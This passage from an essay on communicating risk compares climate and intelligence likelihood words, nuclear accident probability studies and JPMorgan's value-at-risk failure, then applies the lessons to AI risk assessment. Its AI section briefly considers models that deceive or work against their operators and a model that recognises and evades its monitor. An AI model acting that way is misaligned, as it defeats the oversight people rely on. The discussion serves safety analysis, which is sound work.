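This test is strict, since an author who took "likely" to mean 60–90% would fail it by six points. It is more worrying that the authors' ranges widened and moved towards 50% when "high" confidence became "medium". They were changing the probability because confidence was lower, contrary to the guidance against interpreting confidence as a probability. Readers are unlikely to keep the two scales separate if the reports' own authors can't.

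### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability the report's authors meant by each one. One group got no definitions of the likelihood terms, and another could click a button at any time to see the panel's official table. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term, either the panel's own or a narrower one.

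| Term | Official band | Median estimate without a range in the text | Median estimate with a range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no range, readers interpreted the words as closer to the middle of the scale, and their median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. Readers also disagreed more than these medians show. In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%, which is lower than the panel's range for the term. Being able to open the table helped only a little. Printing the range beside the word reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

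Some of the confusion over "unlikely" probably came from the test sentences. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four of them to get enough examples, and one became "it is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Readers who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number. But that can't explain the results for "very likely", whose sentences had no such negatives.

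Budescu and others later tested whether the pattern was limited to Americans, collecting nearly 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers in every sample took the words to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting. Most people put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Lost in translation?* compares the Chinese and British publics and finds that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the official scale and varied more.

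Verma, Howgego and Padma report for the news site SciDev.Net that, in the multi-country study, 27% of readers understood the panel's likelihood terms as intended in the usual format, and 40% did when the numerical range was printed in brackets. The gain was largest for the extreme terms. The share rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

Most people still gave a different number even when the right one was on the page. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that this was because some readers could not keep their own views out of their estimates. If so, these experiments partly measure disagreement with the panel, which no choice of format will remove. The wording of the ranges may also have contributed, since "greater than 66%" leaves the upper end unstated. Wintle, Fraser and other researchers, in their study of probability words, cite an experiment in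 which "66–100%" pulled readers less towards the middle than "> 66%" did.

The panel's authors disagreed about the findings. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, thought the panel should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change because none of the 195 countries' representatives had "raised any serious objection" to the current wording. But people who misread a word don't usually know it, so they don't object, just as Kent's colleagues didn't object to "a serious possibility."

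### Ranges beside the words in intelligence reports

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with the US intelligence agencies' terms. They showed eight sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and asked for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of what the writers meant.

| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
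|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap scores understate how well readers did. Someone who took "very likely" to mean 85–90% was inside the official range of 80–95% but would score only 33%, because their range covers five of the official range's fifteen points. The best estimates are a fairer measure, and they also show a large advantage for the brackets.

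The linked table had so little effect because most people ignored it. Only 47% opened it, and those who did consulted it for an average of two of the eight sentences. A company that defines its risk ratings in an appendix should expect similar behavior from its readers.

Readers did much better with the intelligence scale's terms than with the climate panel's. Wintle and colleagues suggest that non-overlapping bands are less confusing. The intelligence scale's "very likely" also starts at 80% instead of 90%, so a reader who takes the term to mean something closer to 50% is less likely to pick a number outside the band.

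Institutions could redefine the words to match how people already use them, instead of printing the numbers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how Americans interpreted the words and tested them on British and Australian readers. About a quarter of the readers' estimates fell inside the panel's bands, compared with 40% or more for the new ones.

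Part of that gain comes from making the extreme bands wider. In one version "very likely" covers 65–100%, which is harder to misread than 90–100% but much less informative. In the other version "likely" starts at 40%, so authors could apply it to something that will probably not happen. Printing the range in the text avoids this problem because authors can keep the narrow bands.

### Why assessors prefer words

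Most people who have to express uncertainty use words instead of numbers. According to *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018), they find words easier and more natural, and can use them to convey how unsure they are of their own judgement. The preference is stronger when the uncertainty comes from ignorance instead of chance. A phrase like "a fair chance" also can't be proved wrong. Ho and colleagues add that people avoid numbers because numbers make them more accountable and expose their mistakes.

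Listeners, however, tend to prefer numbers. Psychologists call this the preference paradox, because the same person may want to speak in words and hear numbers. In US intelligence, the State Department official who read the Yugoslavia estimate asked Kent for odds, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's readers liked the percentages that several of its analysts distrusted. Assessors who write only in words are therefore putting their own preference ahead of their readers'.

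A word with a range beside it suits both sides, and analysts can get used to writing that way. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, analysts put a score out of ten after each probability word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think the numbers came from a scientific calculation. Over time they accepted the practice, and it drew more attention to the judgements in their reports.

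Budescu recommends that the panel print a range every time it uses one of its terms, and narrow the range when the evidence allows. One finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". In the Illinois experiment, people who saw the panel's usual range took "very likely" to cover 23 percentage points, while those who saw a narrower range took it to cover 11. But readers had no way to check whether the narrower range was justified, and would presumably have believed one that an overconfident author had made up, so the format can spread false precision as easily as it corrects misreadings.

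### Expert readers and very small probabilities

These experiments mostly tested students and members of the public, whereas the main readers of the panel's reports are officials who may have used the scale for years, so Ravindranath may be right that officials understand it better than the public does. Among people who took the test in Wintle's study, those who were better with numbers came closer to the official ranges, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

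Experience with these words, however, does not guarantee that people interpret them as an official scale defines them. Ho and colleagues tested 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts. On average, the Canadians put a "remote chance" at 23% and the British put it at 17%, while the US scale puts it at 1–5%. For most terms, the British analysts' answers were closer to the US scale than to their own service's.

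The figures for "remote chance" are less reliable than they look. The Canadian analysts rated how well each term fitted 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so an analyst who thought it meant 3% had no way to record that. Their answers had a standard deviation of 31 points, so a few very high answers could have raised the average. The results are good evidence that analysts disagree about the term, but they don't reliably show what a typical analyst means by it.

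Kause and colleagues surveyed experts more recently, but these were people who write the reports. None of these experiments tested ministers, regulators or company directors, and none measured whether a misread word led to a worse decision. The closest evidence on decisions is Friedman's hostage-rescue experiment with national security officials.

For anyone who wants to borrow these scales for AI, the lack of evidence on very small probabilities is a bigger gap. The most extreme term in the Illinois experiment was "very unlikely", which covers everything below 10%. Wintle and colleagues also asked about "almost no chance", which the US agencies define as 1–5%, and readers again put it too high. Neither study shows how people would read a term for 1 in 10,000.

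Like the US intelligence scale, the panel's scale has no terms that distinguish between chances below 1%. A lab whose three models gave yearly chances of catastrophe of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 could call all of them "exceptionally unlikely". A safety limit of 1 in 1,000 would fall inside the same band, so the term would not show whether the lab had met it, even with "0–1%" printed beside it.

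Misreading a likelihood word also leads to larger proportional errors at the low end of the scale. Someone who reads a 95% chance as 70% has underestimated it by about a quarter, but someone who reads 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 100 has overestimated it a hundredfold. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, and the consequences of a catastrophe are extremely serious. Assessors with estimates this small should state them as odds, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000", though the experiments on probability words don't show how well officials would understand such odds.

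## Accident probabilities at the US nuclear regulator

The climate panel's and the intelligence agencies' scales have no term for a chance of 1 in 10,000. US nuclear regulators need to express chances that small because the accidents they worry about most are very rare. In 1975 they published a study that estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown. Less than four years later they declared the study's overall risk estimate unreliable, but kept its method.

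### Why officials needed a probability

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the demand for a number to the 1950s. The NRC took over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC relied on a poll of experts for the likelihood of such an accident, and they suggested about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

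A 1965 update raised the possible toll to perhaps 45,000, mainly because reactors had grown. One contractor could show only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which allowed two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

Until 1966 the agency did not need to estimate the probability of a disaster, because it assumed that the containment building around a reactor would hold in any accident. Experts then realised that the melted core of a large reactor might break through the building. Officials could no longer rule out a disaster, so they had to argue that one was improbable enough to accept.

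Outsiders pressed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to prove its claims about accident risk. A senator asked for its unpublished update of an earlier accident study, a court ordered it to consider more hazards in its environmental statements, and the congressional committee overseeing the agency wanted a new accident study. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned that the result would have "a significant lack of precision."

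Some of the agency's leaders already knew what they wanted the study to show. Its general manager hoped that the new report would make people forget the 1957 one. In May 1973 Rasmussen won the commissioners' full support with a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million, although the team had done little of the detailed analysis.

### How fault trees and event trees work

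An event tree starts with a failure and follows what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the smaller faults that could cause it. Engineers can then use records on pumps, valves and operators to estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if it never has.

In a much simplified reactor, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then needs at least one of two pumps, which share a power supply. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the power supply fails 1 time in 1,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail (1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000) or if the power fails (1 in 1,000), for a total of about 1.1 in 1,000. If the core melts, the containment building fails 1 time in 10.

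| What happens after the pipe bursts | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The core melts but the containment holds | about 1 in 1 million |
| The core melts and the containment fails | about 1 in 9 million |

Failure of the shared power supply is a common cause, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. An analyst who overlooked it would underestimate the risk of a melted core by a factor of eleven. The tree also shows that adding a third pump would cut that risk by only about 9%, while an independent backup for the power supply would cut it by about 91%.

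Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in this way and extended the results to the 100 that the industry expected to have by about 1980. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for all 100 reactors. According to Wellock, the results surprised even Rasmussen. A meltdown was far more likely than the one-in-a-million chance officials had long assumed, and the main contributors were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

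### The executive summary and the meteorite

The full study was nearly a foot thick, but most policymakers and members of the public who read any of it read the 12-page executive summary. The summary compared reactors with cars, fires, hurricanes and other hazards. It gave a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, a figure that "coincides with" the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US population centre.

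The notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty as a factor of 5 in either direction for the probability and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths. A probability of 1 in 1,000,000 could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5,000,000, but the sentence about the meteor gave no range.

The comparison also included only deaths soon after an accident. In a later table, the team estimated that an accident with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per reactor-year would cause 170 cancers a year at first, with most cases spread over a few decades. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities", but the team kept "fatalities" in the final version.

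The regulator's press release used another figure from the summary, a 1 in 5 billion yearly chance that someone living near a reactor would die in an accident there. That is consistent with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country, because the study expected most meltdowns to kill nobody quickly. But the figures measure different risks, and the second would probably have astonished someone who had heard only the first.

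Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, a commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations and wanted a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. The reassuring presentation therefore came from within the agency, although the demand for a probability came largely from outside.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a seven-member review group that included past critics and defenders of the study. Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara chaired it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain the error bounds were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

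The reviewers gave the example of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the chance is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

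Bounds that are too narrow can also make the mean estimate too low. Suppose that the estimate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 1 in 20,000, and that 90% of the probability lies within a factor of 5 of the median. The mean is then about 1 in 12,000. If the factor should have been 20 and the median stays the same, the mean rises to about 1 in 3,800, more than three times as high.

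The nuclear industry's reviewers disagreed about how far the study had understated its uncertainty. One industry report, cited in the journal article *WASH-1400* (1981), accepted that the study had perhaps understated the bounds, but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the error bars were most likely too small by a factor of 13, but that the mean risk was 12 times too high. Someone could therefore believe that reactors were safer than the study estimated and still agree with Lewis that it had overstated its precision.

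For cases like the control rods, Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to "a single number", as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. Where data were inadequate, they wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond such bounds. They considered expert judgement necessary but wanted analysts to label it clearly.

The NRC accepted the findings in a policy statement of 18 January 1979. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC staff and not the review's chairman, sent the statement to a licensing appeal board. The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. A staff survey sent with the statement had found only three uses of the study that needed reconsideration, but most of the agency's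 correspondence about it had not properly described its uncertainties.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Regulators had spent years arguing about the study's estimate of total risk and neglected its more useful list of what contributed to that risk.

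Three Mile Island is some evidence that the estimated total of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too low, although a single accident can't settle the question. The US industry had several hundred reactor-years of experience by the time of the accident, and at the estimated rate, the chance of a core melt in 500 reactor-years is only about 2.5%.

### Safety goals and safety margins

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. At the accidental death rate in the 1975 study, that limit is about 1 in 1.6 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer. The NRC also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious damage to the core.

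Under the policy, analysts should compare the mean with the goals, so they can't pick a more convenient average. In the lognormal example, the median of 1 in 20,000 meets the core-damage benchmark however wide the bounds are, but the mean meets it with a factor of 5 and not with a factor of 20. A plant's owner therefore can't ignore the uncertainty, because a wider distribution usually has a higher mean.

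The agency's next major study covered five plants and published distributions, with means, medians and percentiles, instead of relying on headline figures. NRC staff issued a draft in 1989, and the commissioners asked for a peer review because they expected to use the results in policy. The 1975 study had received a hurried review, and outsiders could hardly follow its calculations.

The NRC combines probabilities with engineering judgement in what it calls "risk-informed" regulation, so meeting a numerical goal is not enough on its own. Under its guidance, an owner who wants to change a plant's licence must show that any increase in risk is small. The change must also preserve adequate safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on one another. An owner whose calculation showed that the core would almost never melt still could not remove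 the containment building, which protects people if the calculation is wrong.

### What the numbers made possible

Quantifying the risk let critics identify specific mistakes. Lewis and colleagues observed that the control-rod calculation attracted so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined. On vaguer questions, each side tended to say the other was wrong without being able to prove it.

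The numbers also led to repairs. In one of the two reactors, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 the reactors with that problem had dealt with it. The repair made sense whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, because the analysts only needed to know that this valve contributed more to the risk than other parts did.

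But publishing a calculation does not help if nobody can follow it. Lewis and colleagues compared looking for an explanation in the study's appendices to searching for the verb in a German sentence.

### Applying the method to AI

Supporters of quantitative AI risk assessment see nuclear safety as a precedent, since nuclear engineers began with poor estimates and improved them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose tracing the paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm in society and recording the evidence and assumptions used. Because data are scarce, assessors would place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also breaks AI risks into steps that experts can estimate.

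The bands are a sensible response to the false precision of 1975. But Wisakanto and colleagues' tool also aggregates the results into a report card of risk estimates, and busy readers may treat it the way readers treated the nuclear study's executive summary. The report card should therefore show the range around each estimate and the assumptions that matter most.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to AI than to a power plant. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a plant into pumps, valves and switches with known functions. Developers also retrain and replace their models, so last year's failure rate may not apply to this year's system.

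The lack of past catastrophes is a weaker objection, because Rasmussen's team had no commercial core melts to study either. It did have records of component failures, many from outside the nuclear industry. AI developers could collect some similar records, such as how often a monitor misses a forbidden action or how long staff take to shut a system down. But these would be of little use for estimating the risk from a future model that can recognise the monitor and work around it.

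Deliberate action is the hardest problem. The 1975 study left out sabotage because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with leaving it out. In AI, the main dangers include criminals who misuse a model and models that work against their operators, so an estimate that excluded deliberate action would miss much of the risk that assessors want to measure.

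An attacker, unlike a valve, looks for circumstances in which a safeguard will fail. If a safeguard stops 99% of independent attempts, someone who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through. Adding a second safeguard with the same failure rate would reduce the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000 if the two failed independently. But if both rely on the same underlying model, one trick may defeat them both, just as one power failure stopped both pumps.

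Fault trees are therefore more useful for the systems around an AI model, such as access controls, monitors and emergency shutdown, than for the model's own behaviour. Assessors who can't estimate how likely a model is to deceive its operators could assume that it will try, then work out which safeguards would still work. This could reveal a weakness the safeguards share and the developer can fix, though it would not produce a total probability of catastrophe.

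## Value at risk and the JPMorgan trading losses of 2012

In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, exceeded its limit on value at risk, a single-number estimate of potential trading losses. Two weeks later, a new model cut the estimate in half, and the unit went on to lose about $6 billion. This happened even though banking ought to be one of the easier places to control risk with a single number. A bank finds out every evening how much its traders have made or lost, while a nuclear plant can run for decades without an accident that would test the estimates behind its safety goals.

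### What value at risk measures

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss a portfolio is not expected to exceed on a stated share of days. If a portfolio's one-day 95% VaR is $10 million, its owner expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. The figure is the threshold at which the worst 5% of days begin, though people sometimes mistake it for the worst possible loss.

One way to calculate value at risk (VaR) is to apply the price changes from each of the last 200 trading days to today's holdings and rank the results. The eleventh-largest loss is the 95% VaR, because only ten days, or 5%, were worse. The VaR would be the same whether those ten losses were slightly larger than the eleventh or a hundred times larger.

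Expected shortfall, the average loss on those worst days, does reflect their size. Two portfolios with the same VaR can have very different shortfalls.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall (average loss in the worst 5% of cases) | $12 million | $1 billion |
| What the worst days cost, averaged over all days | $0.6 million a day | $50 million a day |

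Portfolio B has to earn about $53 million on each of its other days to break even. A risk committee that received only the VaR would think the two portfolios were equally risky.

A limit on VaR can also steer traders towards rare, enormous losses. Suppose a trading desk sells insurance against an event with a 4% chance of happening tomorrow, which would cost the desk $1 billion. Ignoring the premium, the desk's 95% VaR is zero, because it loses money in fewer than 5% of cases.

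| | Each desk | Both desks together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least $1 billion | 4% | 7.84% |
| 95% VaR | zero | $1 billion |
| Expected shortfall | $800 million | about $1.03 billion |

A manager who added up the desks' VaRs would get zero, even though the bank has a 1 in 13 chance of losing at least $1 billion tomorrow. Adding up the expected shortfalls gives $1.6 billion, which is too high, but that is a safer error than zero.

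### From an afternoon report to a capital rule

VaR became popular partly because a chief executive wanted a short answer. In the usual account, Dennis Weatherstone, who led J.P. Morgan in the early 1990s, before its merger with Chase, asked for a report at 4.15 each afternoon that measured and explained the firm's risks. Traders measured bonds, shares and currencies in different ways, and VaR let his staff combine them all into one possible loss in dollars. Weatherstone's request does not seem to have ruled out a range or a second figure.

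The bank later published its method for anyone to use. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover trading losses. The requirement was at least three times the loss that a bank was expected not to exceed in 99% of ten-day periods.

The committee also required a test in which supervisors compared a bank's daily results with its one-day 99% VaR over 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three losses larger than the VaR in that period, and a bank with five or more could face a higher multiplier. This was a sensible check on an obvious conflict of interest, since banks built the models themselves and needed less capital if their VaR was lower.

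### How the reported risk fell by half

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, built positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. These positions put the office over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit for four days in a row in January 2012 (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*).

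The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used the bank's emails to trace what happened next, and published its findings in March 2013. The office had also pushed the bank over its firm-wide VaR limit of $125 million. Risk staff notified senior executives and said they expected an improved model by the end of the month. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, agreed to raise the firm-wide limit temporarily to $140 million, replying "I approve." The office's VaR fell from $132 million on 27 January under the old model to $66 million on 30 January under the new one.

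Work on the new model had begun in 2011, and its developers argued that the old one overstated the risk. The breach therefore explains the hurry to approve the model better than the decision to build it. On 23 January the modeller's boss, a trader, told him in writing to "keep the pressure on" the staff checking it. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the description in the bank's 129-page report on the losses of how someone had to run the model by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. The reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it.

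The spreadsheets also contained a formula error. R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?* quotes the bank's explanation that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved each measured change. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would have come out as 4.8% (10 ÷ 210) instead of 9.5% (10 ÷ 105). The bank thought the error had probably lowered the VaR but could not establish by how much. The whole drop cannot be attributed to this error, because the new method was meant to produce a lower figure.

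After the breach ended, the traders kept buying. According to the Senate investigators, the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. In May the bank announced a loss of $2 billion and replaced the new model with the old one. It also corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter, which it had reported to investors as $67 million, to $129 million. The total loss for the year was about $6.2 billion.

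Comparing that loss directly with the VaR would be unfair, because VaR covers one day and the losses built up over months. But the one-day horizon was part of the problem. A one-day figure is most useful to someone who can sell within a day or so, and the office held too much to sell quickly without moving prices against itself. Even from the corrected figure of $129 million, a reader could not have told that losses might reach billions.

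*JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news story reposted by the advocacy group Better Markets, reports that the bank had used at least four VaR models for the portfolio since January 2012. The bank said it made the latest change for consistency with similar products. Anyone who charted the portfolio's VaR over those fifteen months would have had trouble telling changes in the risk from changes in the method.

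### How a limit puts pressure on an estimate

A unit that exceeds a numerical limit can reduce its risk, ask for a higher limit or revise the estimate. Reducing the risk costs money, and JPMorgan's traders would have had to sell at a loss. A higher limit needs approval from someone senior, who then shares the blame if things go wrong. Revising the estimate is easier than either, and it looks like a technical improvement to anyone outside the modelling team.

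The estimate can drift downwards without anyone cheating. Suppose a model has ten flaws, five of which each raise the estimate by 10% and five of which each lower it by the same factor. The flaws cancel out, so the estimate is correct. If the traders look for flaws only when they are over the limit, they will look for the ones that make the estimate too high. Once they fix all five, the estimate is 38% too low, even though every correction was right.

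The limit also affects how carefully people check the figure. JPMorgan's new model halved the VaR, as the traders wanted and executives had been led to expect, so few people had a reason to check the spreadsheets for errors. If the model had doubled the VaR, the traders would presumably have examined every formula.

A firm can reduce the pressure by separating the people who need a low number from the people who calculate it. It can also run the old and new models side by side for a few months and report both results. An executive who saw $132 million and $66 million on the same page would at least have known to ask which was right. But no procedure removes the incentive to lower the number as long as permission to keep trading depends on it.

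### What the board's risk committee knew

Dimon and other senior executives knew about the January breach at the time. The board's Risk Policy Committee, which was supposed to oversee their risk management, was less well informed. The bank's investigations concluded that managers had not told the committee of their concerns about the portfolio in time. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) had already called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter poor.

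A committee of directors then reviewed the board's practices. Its recommendations, summarised in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), included more systematic reports to the Risk Policy Committee on how models are approved, how significant limits are set and what managers do when a unit exceeds one. The directors also wanted clearer presentations on the main risks in each business. They wanted more information about how the numbers were produced rather than a simpler number. The same filing announced that the board had cut Dimon's 2012 pay to $11.5 million, half the previous year's.

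Later in 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what US companies tell investors, found that senior managers had also failed to promptly tell the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the office's controls. The bank agreed to pay about $920 million to US and British authorities over the affair.

### The defence of value at risk

*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, an article published days after the bank announced the loss, reports that experts disagreed over whether VaR had been an "innocent bystander" or a "willing accomplice". There is a good case that it was a bystander. The old model gave a warning in January, when the losses were small and the portfolio was still a fraction of its later size, but managers stopped the warning by replacing the model.

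Other measures gave warnings too. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. In February a measure designed for complex credit trades indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The figure was meant to be a loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it was partly luck that it came close to the actual loss. The result was still a reason to find out what had changed. A better single measure would not have helped managers who ignored the ones they had.

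VaR is also useful as one tool among several. It measures the risk of different kinds of trades in the same unit, so managers can compare desks and notice when one is taking more risk than usual. Joe Nocera's 2009 article in the *New York Times Magazine* describes how Goldman Sachs used it this way in December 2006, when several indicators, including VaR, suggested a problem in the bank's mortgage business. The mortgage desk had also lost money ten days in a row. Executives took these signs as a reason to investigate, and after meeting they decided to reduce the bank's exposure, months before the mortgage market collapsed.

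GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* called reform or replacement of VaR overdue, but also warned that even the best models can fail. The warning is more important in JPMorgan's case, because the bank replaced a usable model with a worse one.

### Expected shortfall and stress tests

The Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall a week before JPMorgan announced its loss, in response to the financial crisis of 2008 rather than the London Whale. The final rules, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, use the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, based on a period of market stress. They also assume that some holdings take much longer than ten days to sell, which addresses one of the weaknesses that JPMorgan's losses exposed. The United States, the European Union and Britain postponed the rules.

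The committee chose 2.5% so that the change would mainly affect portfolios with extreme losses. If a portfolio's results follow a bell curve, its expected shortfall at that level is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as its 99% VaR of 2.33. Portfolios prone to very large losses, like Portfolio B, get a much higher figure than before.

Expected shortfall is still an average. A portfolio that loses $1 billion on each of its five worst days has the same shortfall as one that loses $10 million on four of them and $4.96 billion on the fifth. A bank with $3 billion of capital could survive any one of those days with the first portfolio, but the second could bankrupt it in a single day. The calculation also needs the same inputs as VaR, so JPMorgan's faulty formula would have lowered expected shortfall as well.

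Expected shortfall is also harder to check. Only about six days in a trading year fall in the worst 2.5%, and the average loss on those days depends heavily on the largest one. The committee therefore kept VaR for testing banks' models against their daily results.

Stress tests do not require a probability. Supervisors or the bank choose a scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and calculate what the bank would lose. The Federal Reserve has run such tests on large US banks since 2009 and publishes results for each one. Directors can easily understand the result and can argue about the scenario, but the test does not measure how likely the scenario is or account for dangers that nobody included. A bank that knows the scenario in advance can also arrange its holdings to do well in it.

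### What carries over to AI

JPMorgan's faulty model was in use for a little over three months. Daily trading results make errors of that size hard to hide for long. If gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, a bank that reports half its true 95% VaR will lose more than the reported figure on about one day in five, rather than one in twenty. Over sixty trading days, that is about twelve such losses instead of the expected three.

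An AI developer has no such record for catastrophes. Suppose a lab changes its method and its estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.0% under the old estimate and 99.9% under the new one, so ten such years would provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

The pressure from a limit applies to AI risk estimates more easily than the test against daily results does. Like a trading desk over its limit, a lab whose estimate is above its threshold has to give something up, by delaying a release or adding safeguards, or else revise the estimate. It can sometimes change the threshold too, because frontier labs write many of their own. The JPMorgan case is evidence of how this pressure can affect estimates inside a company with professional risk staff, independent model reviewers and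 a board committee, but not evidence that any AI lab has revised an estimate for this reason.

Later events are so unlikely to expose a mistake that a lab's board has to examine a change of method when the lab makes it. The directors would need the results from both methods, the reasons for the change, and the name of whoever asked for it. They would also need to know whether the old estimate was over the limit at the time.

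## Frontier labs' one-word ratings and capability thresholds

The directors of a frontier lab have no daily trading results to check a rating such as "very low" against, so they have to judge it by the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's company-wide risk reports of February and August 2026 set out that reasoning at length.

### Who approves Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report only after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it and decided what to do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company also sends them colleagues' criticism of the draft.

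The board has more control over the rules than over the ratings. It approves any change to the policy, including changes to its thresholds, after consulting the Trust. It also receives quarterly updates on staff complaints that the company has broken the policy. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report, so a sceptical researcher can object.

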